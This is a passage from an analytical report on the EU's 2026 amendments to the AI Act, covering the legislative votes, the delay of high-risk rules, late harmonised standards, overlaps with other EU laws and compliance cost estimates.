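The fixed dates that lawmakers adopted were the latest ones in the Commission's proposal, so companies kept the maximum delay and no longer risked an earlier start. The people whom the rules protect, such as job applicants, lost the chance of earlier protection if the support arrived early. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the rules will start without them, as they would have under the Commission's version.

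Denmark saw this problem and wanted the Commission to publish guidance on the high-risk requirements at least six months before they applied. Lawmakers put a softer version in the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), writing that the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in time. A preamble explains a law but creates no obligation by itself. Lawmakers also set binding deadlines for particular guidance, but these are tight. For example, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, three months before the Annex III rules begin.

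### Votes and negotiations

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, proposing 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, according to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*. Five days later, Parliament's two responsible committees backed fixed dates by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament followed later that month by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

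The negotiations between the two institutions were harder. Parliament and the Council failed in their first attempt to reach a deal in April, according to *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a report by SCL, a British association of technology lawyers. Both sides already wanted fixed dates, so the length of the delay was probably not the obstacle. During the talks, the heads of Airbus, ASML, Siemens and SAP wrote an open letter about overlapping rules for industrial AI, which lawmakers were still arguing over.

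The new law had to be in force before 2 August 2026, or the high-risk rules would start that day as originally planned. Finland warned in February that adding new prohibitions to the text would bring adoption "ever closer" to that date and leave companies and public bodies without enough notice. Belgium supported Spain's proposed ban on sexual deepfakes but did not want it to delay the rest of the text. In spring 2026, companies could keep spending money to prepare for a deadline that almost everyone expected to move, or trust the politicians to move it and risk being unprepared.

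Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The Commission welcomed the deal in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), although lawmakers had removed its proposed trigger. Member states' ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the EU confirmed compromise text on Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

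Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by a much smaller majority than in March, with 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the centre-right European People's Party voted for the law almost unanimously, and large majorities of the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens also supported it. The three groups furthest to the right accounted for 135 of the abstentions. Most of the opposition came from the Left, whose members voted 31 to 8 against.

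French members stood out, with 57 of the 73 who voted abstaining and only seven voting in favour. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, describes growing divisions behind the comfortable majority and notes that French liberals and Socialists largely abstained, against the line of their groups. These results do not amount to a vote against the delay, because members were voting on the whole package, and some who abstained in June may have wanted more relief for companies.

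The Council adopted the law on 29 June, 222 days after the Commission had proposed it, compared with 47 days for the sustainability delay. The Official Journal published it on 24 July. Lawmakers had shortened the usual waiting period, so it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. In hindsight, Caroli's point about procedure looks strong. Both institutions had agreed on the new dates by March, so a separate law containing only those dates could probably have passed by early spring, giving companies several months' certainty instead of six days.

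### What the executives asked for and what they got

The table compares the letter with the law. The two-year dates follow from adding 24 months to the original ones.

| Rules | Original start | With a two-year pause | Adopted start | Months asked / granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | 2 August 2025 | 24 / 0 |
| Annex III high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 24 / 16 |
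| Annex I high-risk systems | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 | 2 August 2028 | 24 / 12 |

The last row assumes that the executives wanted two more years for each deadline, in which case they got half the delay they wanted for Annex I systems. If they wanted every high-risk rule to start in August 2028, they got that date for those systems.

The delay helped companies like Personio most, if Personio's personnel software matches a use listed in Annex III, and it helped Philips somewhat. Mistral and Black Forest Labs got no delay of their main obligations as model developers. Lawmakers gave companies four more months, until 2 December 2026, to meet the duty to mark AI-generated content, which the letter may also have covered. This extension applies only to systems already on the market before August 2026. The Commission had proposed six months.

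Whether lawmakers met the executives' vaguer request for simpler rules is harder to judge. The new law relaxes the duty to train staff in AI. Companies must still take measures to support their employees' knowledge, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty and have governments encourage training instead. Lawmakers also extended some concessions for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category, though these concessions don't help companies as large as Airbus or TotalEnergies. Other changes cover machinery and other products where the Act overlaps with sector rules.

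In November 2025, the Commission announced that it was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which should help with one of the two complaints Mirakl had made in July. The other complaint was about differences between national regulators. Lawmakers centralised some supervision in the AI Office, but only for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, for those whose provider also developed the underlying model. Mirakl builds on other companies' models, so it will generally still deal with national authorities.

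By contrast, the change puts any chatbot that Mistral builds on its own model under the AI Office, which already supervised the model. When the Office investigates such a system, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. They can fine a company for breaking the rules and, if it refuses to cooperate, add a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Commission estimated that its new tasks, which include running a test environment for AI developers, would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

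The executives had not asked for a new prohibition either. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for this purpose, or if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the ban with the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. By making the AI Act stricter, the ban helped a law that began as relief for business win votes from the left of the Parliament, or at least made the law easier to defend there.

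### How much the letter mattered

The timing suggests that the executives do not deserve most of the credit for the law. Poland and the Czech Republic had asked for a delay in June, and Virkkunen was already talking about a decision on a delay in the week of the letter. Four months later, the Commission's draft still had no new dates for the AI Act. If the letter had persuaded the Commission, they should have appeared sooner. This evidence is not conclusive, since officials may have been working on the dates in a separate document that journalists had not seen.

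The proposal also differed from the letter in content. The Commission offered to delay only the rules for high-risk systems, and tied the delay to the availability of support. This was close to what Virkkunen had described to Politico and covered the same rules as Draghi's proposal. Lawmakers then replaced the condition about support with fixed dates. The executives would presumably have wanted this, but so did Denmark, Ireland and the American technology lobby. The German AI Association is the clearest case of a signatory requesting a specific change that lawmakers then made, though it was one of many asking for it.

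The Commission does not mention the letter in the explanation of its proposal. This is weak evidence that the letter had no influence, because officials seldom credit a group of companies with changing their minds. The Commission does say it held "a large number of bilateral meetings" with interested parties in 2025. Records of such meetings can show who had access to the Commission and when, but not which arguments persuaded it.

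The German parliament's lobby register contains a paper written during the 2026 negotiations, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, which does not name the organisation behind it. The paper asked lawmakers to pause the whole Act until at least August 2028, including the general-purpose rules that already applied, but they refused. It also asked them to exempt systems with effective safeguards from the ban on sexual deepfakes, and the final law contains a protection of that kind. Parliament had proposed one before the lobbyists endorsed it, so its inclusion shows that lawmakers agreed with the lobbyists, not that the lobbyists influenced them.

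The delay also has other explanations, some of them stronger. One is that governments were not ready themselves. Hanane Taidi, who heads an international association of testing and inspection companies, told Euronews that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, without which nobody can approve the bodies that test high-risk systems. Caroli considers this a bigger problem than the missing standards. Companies can show compliance without a standard, but the law cannot work without someone to enforce it. Governments therefore had their own reason to want more time. Ireland supported further study of a German idea to extend the deadline for setting up national authorities, or to hold off legal action against states that had missed it.

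The law was also part of the EU's wider campaign for simpler rules. In its press release on the final adoption, the Council traces the law back to October 2024, when national leaders asked for action on Draghi's report, and to a declaration in Budapest the following month that called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission had put forward ten packages of amendments since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals, and would have turned to digital law even if the executives had not written their letter.

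Critics of the law attribute the concessions to American pressure, and Reuters reported their view that Europe was caving in to Big Tech. American pressure does not explain well what lawmakers granted, because they kept the general-purpose rules, which matter most to companies such as OpenAI and Google as model developers. Large American companies that sell recruitment or education software do benefit from the high-risk delay, but so do their European competitors.

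The delay would probably have happened without the letter, because by July 2025 the missing standards, the unprepared governments and the simplification campaign already made one likely. The letter may still have made it easier by letting the Commission present a delay as something well-known European manufacturers wanted rather than as a concession to Washington, though that effect can't be measured. The executives did not get a pause for general-purpose models, the request that set their appeal apart from Draghi's.

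### More time for the same rules

Industry and its critics were both dissatisfied with the result. Before the law passed, the Federation of German Industries complained that the Commission's proposal did "not yet deliver genuine simplification". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, an analysis by several campaign groups, argues that the Commission should have helped companies and authorities apply the Act instead of reopening it before some of its main safeguards took effect.

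The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo shares the omnibus's aim of reducing the burden on companies but thinks it failed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published in Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026, Raposo argues that the Act's main problems lie in its design. The same standards have to serve healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one field may mean little in another. Few testing bodies are competent to assess a product under several EU laws at once, and the division of responsibilities between national authorities and the AI Office is still unclear. Raposo concludes that the omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain", because a company that could not comply in 2026 for any of these reasons may be no better off when the new deadline arrives.

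This is largely the objection that Roland Busch of Siemens had made to a pause alone in July 2025. It applies to some problems better than others. If a standard is only late, more time solves the problem, provided the standard arrives. Time can also help with the shortage of testing bodies, which need to hire experts and win approval. But it doesn't help when a standard is too general to be useful or when two authorities claim the same case. Raposo's complaint about the computing threshold for general-purpose models is weaker. She objects that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it, but those developers are also the most likely to build such a model.

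Raposo also gives lawmakers too little credit when she welcomes the ban on sexual deepfakes but calls the changes overall "more cosmetic than real". The law narrows the definition of a safety component, for instance, to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. That could take some products out of the high-risk category, which matters more to their makers than an extra year. But several of the promised simplifications still depend on the Commission, which has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product-safety law already protects people well enough for parts of the AI Act not to apply. If it meets that deadline, companies will have a year to adapt before the Annex I rules start.

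The next opportunity to change the Act may come from the "digital fitness check", the broader review of EU digital law that the executives mentioned in their letter. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre, gives the first quarter of 2027 as the planned date for its adoption. The review may not lead to a proposal to change the AI Act, and there is little time for a second delay. The omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission proposed new dates on 31 March 2027 and lawmakers moved at the same speed, the change would take effect on 6 December, four days after the Annex III rules had begun to apply.

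## Whether the rules were unready and overlapping: official records and legal texts

The executives were right that the high-risk rules were not ready. When they wrote their letter in July 2025, Europe's standards bodies had already missed one deadline for the technical standards, and a year later all but one of the main standards were still drafts. Their complaint about overlapping rules was only partly right. The AI Act does repeat duties from older laws, but the amount of repetition depends on the product, and a company can often meet the old and new duties with the same work.

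### What was late

A company preparing for the high-risk rules relies on four things it cannot produce itself: harmonised standards, the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, national authorities, and notified bodies to test some products.

| Support | Due | July 2025 | Latest recorded state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard on quality management | April 2025, later August 2026 | In drafting | Out since July 2026 |
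| Standard on risk management | Same | In drafting | Draft; German consultation ended 11 November 2026 |
| Standard on cybersecurity | Same | In drafting | Draft; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets and conformity assessment | Same | In drafting | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Guidelines on high-risk classification | 2 February 2026 | Deadline seven months away | In preparation in November 2025; lawmakers still called guidance late in July 2026 |
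| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Deadline a month away | Lawmakers still called them late in July 2026 |
| Notified bodies | In time for the high-risk rules | Rules for appointing them not yet in effect | Appointments behind schedule in November 2025; lawmakers eased the procedure in July 2026 |

Only the standards were overdue when the executives sent their letter. Governments still had a month to name their authorities, and the Commission had until February 2026 to explain the high-risk categories. The executives' complaint was therefore partly a prediction, which later proved correct. In the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, officials reported delays in appointing authorities and testing bodies, and listed a dozen sets of guidelines they were still preparing.

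By July 2026 JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. The total overstates the committee's progress on the AI Act. One of the 18 documents sets out the skills a professional AI ethicist should have. The Commission had requested standards on ten subjects for the high-risk rules, and the committee had finished one, quality management.

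EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, on how a provider organises its work: who is responsible for what, how the company controls changes to a system and which records it keeps. CEN-CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) with the words "This standard changes everything". It doesn't tell an engineer how to test a system's accuracy or protect it against attack. If the high-risk rules had started on 2 August 2026 as planned, the firm with the CV-sorting tool would have had a standard about three weeks old for its own procedures, but none for the tool.

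Even that standard may not yet have given the firm the presumption of conformity, because the European Commission starts reviewing a standard only after it is published, according to the Commission's FAQ. In June 2026 the iTeh Standards website still marked the standard "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force from 14 October 2026, but that date could refer to the Official Journal listing or only to the standard's adoption by national standards bodies.

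### Why the standards took so long

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, which gave the committee 23 months. The law did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so for more than half of that time the experts were supposed to write detailed instructions for a law whose final text they did not have.

They also started slowly. The project for the risk management standard began on 9 April 2024, 11 months after the request, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body. The committee did not approve a project for the quality management standard until October 2024, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter article on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. That left six months before the deadline.

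Normally, experts draft a European standard, national standards bodies put the draft out for public comment and vote on it (the "enquiry"), the experts work through the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. Six months would have been short for these steps even if everyone had agreed. The quality management draft did not reach the enquiry until October 2025.

In a presentation to member states, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the committee's secretariat gave three reasons for the delay: the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, agreement among people from more than 20 countries takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. All three are plausible, but they concern drafting, and the project dates suggest that a large part of the delay came before drafting began.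 The presentation also came from people responsible for the delay, who had reason to emphasize the difficulty of the task.

In spring 2025 the Commission issued a new request for standards with a new deadline of August 2026, when most high-risk rules were to start. Even standards delivered on time would have left companies no time to apply them before then. By September 2025 the secretariat expected only the first standards to be ready in the second half of 2026.

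The standards bodies then tried to speed up. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that at the end of September they stopped accepting new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, and in mid-October they set up small drafting groups of experts already active in the committee. They also decided that a draft that passed the enquiry vote could skip the formal vote.

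CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that, when that vote is skipped, the two bodies will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which the committee will start preparing straight after publication. Companies that the measure is meant to help may therefore build their procedures around the first version and have to revise them soon afterwards. The standards bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary.

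The formal vote on the quality management standard closed on 11 June 2026, almost six months ahead of the date in the iTeh catalogue. The cybersecurity standard was due to enter its enquiry in August 2025 but did not do so until 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

### A promise of standards "next month"

Even the Commission gave conflicting signals about when the standards would be ready. At its briefing on 4 July 2025, the journalist who asked about Virkkunen's Politico interview said she had also told Politico that the standards would be ready the next month. The journalist told Regnier that this was incorrect, because nobody expected them before summer 2026. Regnier answered that the Commission was not writing the standards and that he had no exact timeline. In reply to another question, he said that if Virkkunen expected them next month, "we'll take it from there".

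The journalist was right, since the first standard appeared a year later and the Commission itself had just moved the deadline to August 2026. Virkkunen's remark was quoted second-hand at the briefing, so she may have meant something narrower, such as a progress report due in August. Regnier could have said so, but he didn't correct the claim.

A company listening to the Commission in the first week of July could have concluded either that the standards were a month away or that they were more than a year away. The difference mattered because Virkkunen had linked a possible delay to the state of the standards. The executives had asked for predictable rules and had reason to complain about this.

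### How the argument entered the law

A year later, lawmakers adopted almost all of the readiness argument. They wrote in recital 2 of the preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk rules, that late standards and late national preparations had made compliance "heavier than expected". In recital 40, they added that common specifications (the Commission's fallback for missing standards) and "alternative guidance" were also late. They concluded there that keeping the August 2026 date would risk a significant and unjustified rise in costs.

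These recitals are good evidence of delay, because member states had to approve a text that attributes it partly to their own failure to set up authorities, and governments rarely volunteer such admissions. The recitals are weaker evidence of harm, since neither gives a figure for the extra cost. Project dates and missed deadlines cannot show how many companies postponed a product or how much money they wasted because a standard was missing.

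The two recitals also support only part of the executives' request, because they say nothing about general-purpose models.

The new dates may still be too early to give companies the full year with finished standards that Virkkunen had reportedly wanted. The quality management standard was published about six months after its enquiry ended. The German consultation on the draft risk management standard ran until 11 November 2026 (DIN, 2026). At the same pace, that standard would come out around May 2027, and the Commission would still have to review it. Providers of Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, would have less than seven months before their rules start in December 2027. Makers of medical devices and other Annex I products would have about 15 months.

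### Whether companies could have complied without standards

Defenders of the original date can reply that harmonised standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied without them. Caroli had made much the same point.

This is legally correct for most Annex III systems, including the CV-sorting tool. But the firm cannot be certain that an authority will accept its methods. For example, it has to decide for itself how to test the tool for bias and be ready to defend that choice.

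In July 2025 the firm could read a draft only if it had someone on a standards committee, because the first public consultation did not open until October. The reply had become stronger by autumn 2026, when the firm could buy the draft risk management standard from DIN for €173.40. A draft gives no presumption of conformity and may change, but it shows an engineer what the experts consider good practice.

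That draft also makes the wait for standards look less decisive. According to DIN, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. The firm would still have to decide how many suitable applicants its software may wrongly reject. This gives some support to Vera Lúcia Raposo's complaint in Verfassungsblog that standards written for every sector may mean little in a particular one. A company that could not make that decision in 2025 will still have to make it when the standard is finished.

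The reply that the standards are voluntary fails for two groups of companies. Providers of biometric systems must go to a notified body if they have not followed the standards in full. Some makers of regulated products face a similar problem. Toy-safety law, for instance, lets a manufacturer certify its own toy if it has followed harmonised standards. Under Article 43 of the amended Act, a maker whose toy contains high-risk AI can use this route only if standards or common specifications cover every AI requirement and it has applied them. Until these exist, the maker needs an outside test, and governments have been slow to appoint the bodies that can do it.

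The argument that standards are voluntary also doesn't address the missing authorities, because a company that can write its own test plan still can't appoint a regulator. The case for more time was strongest where a company needed both a standard and a testing body and neither was available. It was weakest for a large software provider that checks its own product.

### Which duties the AI Act shares with other laws

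The executives did not name any law that overlaps with the AI Act. *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification* (Braun, Grützmacher and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers product security. The paper, whose seven authors are mostly academic lawyers, finds parallel duties to keep records, assess risks, secure systems and report incidents.

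Duties with similar names can involve different work. For example, the paper pairs the GDPR's register of data processing with the AI Act's logs. The register lists what personal data a company uses and why, while the logs are generated automatically as an AI system runs, so a company would gain little from merging them. Risk assessments overlap more. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers, for example, has to consider discrimination and privacy under both laws.

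The paper expresses more concern about cases where two laws apply and neither clearly takes priority. EU lawmakers often write that one law applies "without prejudice" to another, which leaves companies and eventually courts to work out what that means. In 2026, lawmakers kept a similar clause saying that the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, apart from two exceptions.

One of those exceptions deals with a conflict between the AI Act and the GDPR. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias, and they may need information on ethnicity or health to do so, but the GDPR tightly restricts its use. The AI Act lets them use it under six conditions. For instance, they must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. In 2026 lawmakers extended this permission to companies that deploy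 high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI.

The cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap, but the law had largely dealt with this by the time the executives wrote their letter. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system that meets that act's requirements, and has the declaration to prove it, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Lawmakers copied this rule into the AI Act in 2026 only to make it easier to find.

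Incident reporting is more complicated. Braun and colleagues give the example of a single cyberattack that triggers duties under four laws. A company normally has 72 hours to report a data breach under the GDPR, 24 hours to give a first warning under the Cyber Resilience Act and up to 15 days to report under the AI Act. The AI Act's duty applies only if the attack causes a serious incident, such as injury to a person, so many attacks would not trigger it, but a company still has to check. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single reporting channel for cybersecurity incidents in a separate bill.

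Lawmakers' own words support the complaint that the rules are unclear. In recital 7 of the 2026 law, they admitted that the Act's definition of a safety component was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their system was one. This is a serious defect because the answer can decide whether the high-risk rules apply. Braun and colleagues also found it unclear when a company that adapts a general-purpose system takes on the provider's duties. Mirakl raised a similar objection in July 2025.

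The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposed amendments, reports that companies and other interested parties had often asked for "clarity on [the rules'] application" rather than changes to them. Braun and colleagues likewise argue that deregulation would not solve the problem of unclear rules. They would let a company count a duty it has met under one law towards an equivalent duty under another.

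Their study is a legal analysis and does not measure what any company spent. Lawyers can compare legal articles to find duties that a company might have to perform twice, but this does not show how many hours the repetition takes or whether it stops anyone from launching a product.

### Example: software that reads medical scans

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in lung scans. The software is itself a medical device, and because it helps doctors diagnose disease, it generally needs approval from a notified body under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. That makes it high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act. The company must also follow the GDPR when it handles patients' scans. The table shows how the main duties fit together.

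| Duty | Under existing law | What the AI Act adds | One set of documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Required for medical devices | Risks specific to AI, such as bias | Yes |
| Quality management | Required for medical devices | Procedures for managing data and AI models | Yes |
| Technical file | Required for medical devices | Details of the model, its data and its tests | Yes, a single file |
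| Outside check | Notified body assesses the device | The AI requirements, in the same assessment | Yes, if the body is qualified for both |
| Training data | GDPR limits the use of patients' data | A search for gaps and bias in the data | Partly; much of the work is new |
| Logs and human oversight | General rules on safe design and use | Automatic logs; means for a doctor to overrule the software | New work, but it goes in the same file |
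| Incident reports | Harm to patients | Breaches of fundamental rights only | No, a separate report |

The Act lets the company combine the overlapping paperwork, and the company doesn't need a second quality department or certificate. Most of the extra effort goes into checking data and designing oversight, where medical-device law is less specific. For example, if the training scans came mostly from men, the software might miss more tumours in women. A careful manufacturer would check for this anyway, but the AI Act explicitly requires the check and lets the notified body ask for the training data.

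The AI Act and medical-device law overlap only narrowly on accident reporting, the duty that looks most obviously duplicated. If diagnostic software misses a tumour and a patient dies, the company reports the death under medical-device law. The AI Act requires a separate report only when the incident breaches laws protecting fundamental rights.

The hospital also has duties, though fewer than critics of the Act sometimes imply. The GDPR will usually require it to assess the effect on patients' privacy. It does not need the AI Act's separate assessment of fundamental rights, which covers Annex III systems. A public hospital that used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first would need both assessments. Since the 2026 amendments, it can refer to its privacy assessment in the fundamental rights assessment instead of repeating the same material.

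The software company cannot use compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to show that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to medical devices. It has to show that it meets them within its medical-device approval.

A bigger practical problem is finding a notified body that can carry out the combined assessment, because a body with long experience of pacemakers may have no staff who can assess a neural network. Under the 2026 law, notified bodies need approval for both the type of product and the technology. The scan software would fall under one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images and video.

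Lawmakers tried to ease this shortage. A testing body can submit one application for approval under both the AI Act and a product-safety law, if the product law allows it. Bodies already approved under product-safety law can also assess AI before they have separate approval, provided the authorities have checked that they meet certain conditions, including technical competence. It is unclear how long they can do so. In recital 18, lawmakers describe a period of 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end about six months before the Annex I rules begin. In the article itself, they require the bodies only to apply for approval by 28 January 2028. If the recital's limit applies, a manufacturer could not use a body that still lacks separate approval for an assessment in spring 2028.

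The company may not need the assessment by then, because the Act's exemption for products already on sale now covers software first sold before 2 August 2028. A product loses the exemption if its design changes significantly. This could matter more for AI than for an X-ray tube, because a software company may want to retrain its model every few months.

### Two answers to the same question

In recital 37 of the 2026 law, lawmakers wrote that the AI Act complements product-safety law "without duplicating" it, because the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. But in recital 42, they acknowledged that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps".

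Part of the difference comes from the products. The medical-device rules were not written with machine learning in mind, so the AI Act adds requirements they lack. But the Machinery Regulation of 2023 already covers safety components that learn and change their own behaviour. A company that builds a robot arm with such a component could therefore face two sets of AI requirements for the same function, which makes its complaint stronger than the scan company's.

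But recital 37 overstates the case even for other products. If there were no duplication, companies would not need the options for combining paperwork listed in the same recital, or the guidelines on using them due from the Commission by 1 August 2027. Lawmakers also gave the Commission the power to stop parts of the AI Act from applying where product law already protects people equally well. They evidently thought some duplication existed or might be found.

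The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A robot maker will then have one main law to follow, but not necessarily fewer duties, because the new requirements must give protection "consistent with" the AI Act. It must also wait for the Commission to write them. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the maker can rely on the AI Act's standards, most of which are unfinished.

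Lawmakers were more cautious with the remaining Annex I products that follow the AI Act directly, including medical devices, lifts and toys. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules it can make without a full legislative procedure. These acts must specify which AI Act duties can be limited for which products, without lowering the overall level of protection. For the scan software, the duty to manage risk is more likely to be limited than the duty to look for bias in training data, because medical-device law already requires risk management in detail.

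Companies may have less than a year to use this relief before the rules apply. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another three. If the Commission waits until the last day and lawmakers take the full six months, the relief will arrive in February 2028, half a year before the rules it modifies apply. A cautious manufacturer would probably have prepared for the full set of duties by then.

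Lawmakers also told the Commission to request joint standards, which a manufacturer's engineers could follow to meet the AI Act and its product-safety law together. These could help the scan company more than any exemption. But they are supposed to build on AI Act standards that have already been listed in the Official Journal, so the delay in those standards also holds up one of the main remedies for overlap.

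Braun and colleagues predicted that the Commission's original proposal would not reduce companies' obligations. Lawmakers later added the change for machinery and the new delegated acts, which go further on overlap than anything the Commission had proposed. Whether the prediction still holds depends on texts the Commission has not yet written.

In a joint statement in March 2026, described by Niestadt, several business organisations argued that lawmakers should go further and put the AI requirements for every sector with its own product-safety law into that law. But the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that planned changes to the Medical Devices Regulation could leave medical AI outside the AI Act's safeguards. For the scan software, this dispute is mainly about the checks on training data, the logs and the doctor's power to overrule it. If medical devices followed machinery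 out of the AI Act, these protections would depend on what lawmakers or the Commission wrote into medical-device law.

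## What compliance costs: estimates, company surveys and investment studies

A small software company with one high-risk system might spend €185,000 to €260,000 on the AI Act in its first year if it has to set up a quality management system, and about a third of that if it already has one. Both estimates are adapted from a 2021 study, when the Act was still a draft. This expense could hurt a start-up but would be minor for a large manufacturer. The executives' claim that the rules endanger European AI developers is therefore plausible for some small ones. There is much less evidence that the rules hold back the use of AI across industry.

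### How researchers arrived at the 2021 figures

The Commission hired the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to estimate what the AI Act would cost. No company had yet complied with it, so the researchers had to rely on assumptions. Their report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), uses a hypothetical average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. It lists the tasks that five planned requirements would create, such as checking training data and writing instructions, and estimates the time each task takes using standard tables from the German statistical office.

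The tasks came to 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. The researchers added €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for extra data. The total is €29,277 per system each year, or 17% of the development cost. More than a third of that is for making the system accurate and robust.

The total depends heavily on wages. Most of the experts at a workshop held for the study thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. At €64 an hour, the cost per system would be about €53,000. The estimate also leaves out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, whom small firms without legal staff are the most likely to need.

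However, the €29,277 includes work that a careful company would do without any law. Renda and colleagues estimated that existing good practice and growing experience would cut the cost to €18,629 by 2025. They did not know how well prepared each sector was, so they assumed that sectors using a lot of data were better prepared. That may be true of IT companies, but it is a rough guide for hospitals or banks.

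In the study, setting up quality management costs far more, at €193,000 to €330,000 plus €71,400 a year, and the evidence is even narrower. The figures come from interviews with one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, which signed the executives' letter four years later. Cobbaert described what a company with 100 employees would pay to bring one medical device to market. Of the eleven people at the workshop who answered a survey about the figures, six thought these were the most realistic.

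About a third of the one-off cost pays for outside audits and reviews, because the researchers expected the AI Act to follow the certification process for medical devices. Under the final Act, most providers of Annex III systems check their own products instead. Of the €71,400 a year, €62,400 is the salary of a full-time employee who keeps the quality management up to date. The researchers included this salary even for companies that already had quality management, although they wrote that for those companies it was part of normal business. The extra yearly cost for such a company would be closer to €9,000, the price of an annual audit.

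The study's total for the whole economy is even weaker. The researchers divided forecasts of AI spending by €170,000 to estimate the number of systems, then assumed that 10% would be high-risk. This gave compliance costs of €347 million to €726 million for the EU in 2025, excluding certification. They acknowledged that nobody knew the real share of high-risk systems.

### What has replaced them

The Commission used lower figures when it proposed the Act, in its *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021). It repeated the main ones in November 2025: at most about €10,000 for a company that provides a high-risk system and already follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The gap between €10,000 and €29,277 largely reflects how much of the required work a company already does.

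Nothing has properly replaced these estimates. The European Commission wrote in the staff paper accompanying its amendments that there were no reliable calculations of compliance costs, because most of the rules did not apply yet or had only just started to. It based its new estimates on the old ones and a small survey.

It also collected figures at an online roundtable with about ten business representatives in September 2025. A business association put the cost of each high-risk project at €100,000, ten times the Commission's maximum, and the cost of integrating another company's high-risk system at €25,000. One company said it had ten people working on the AI Act, another said about 20, and a third had assigned two people, half its legal team. The Commission published these numbers without a breakdown, so readers cannot tell how much of the €100,000 the association's members would have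 spent anyway.

### A small company with one high-risk system

In this example, the firm with the CV-sorting tool has 50 employees. Renda and colleagues scaled down Cobbaert's figures by treating half of most set-up costs as fixed and reducing the other half in line with the number of staff. The table follows their method but leaves out outside audits, which this firm does not need.

| Cost | No quality management yet | Quality management already in place |
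|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading quality management | €60,000–120,000 | €4,000 |
| Staff training and paperwork for it | €3,200 | €2,900 |
| Information security system | €22,500 | €22,500 |
| Documentation of the tool | €7,500–22,500 | €7,500–22,500 |
| **One-off costs** | **€93,000–168,000** | **€37,000–52,000** |
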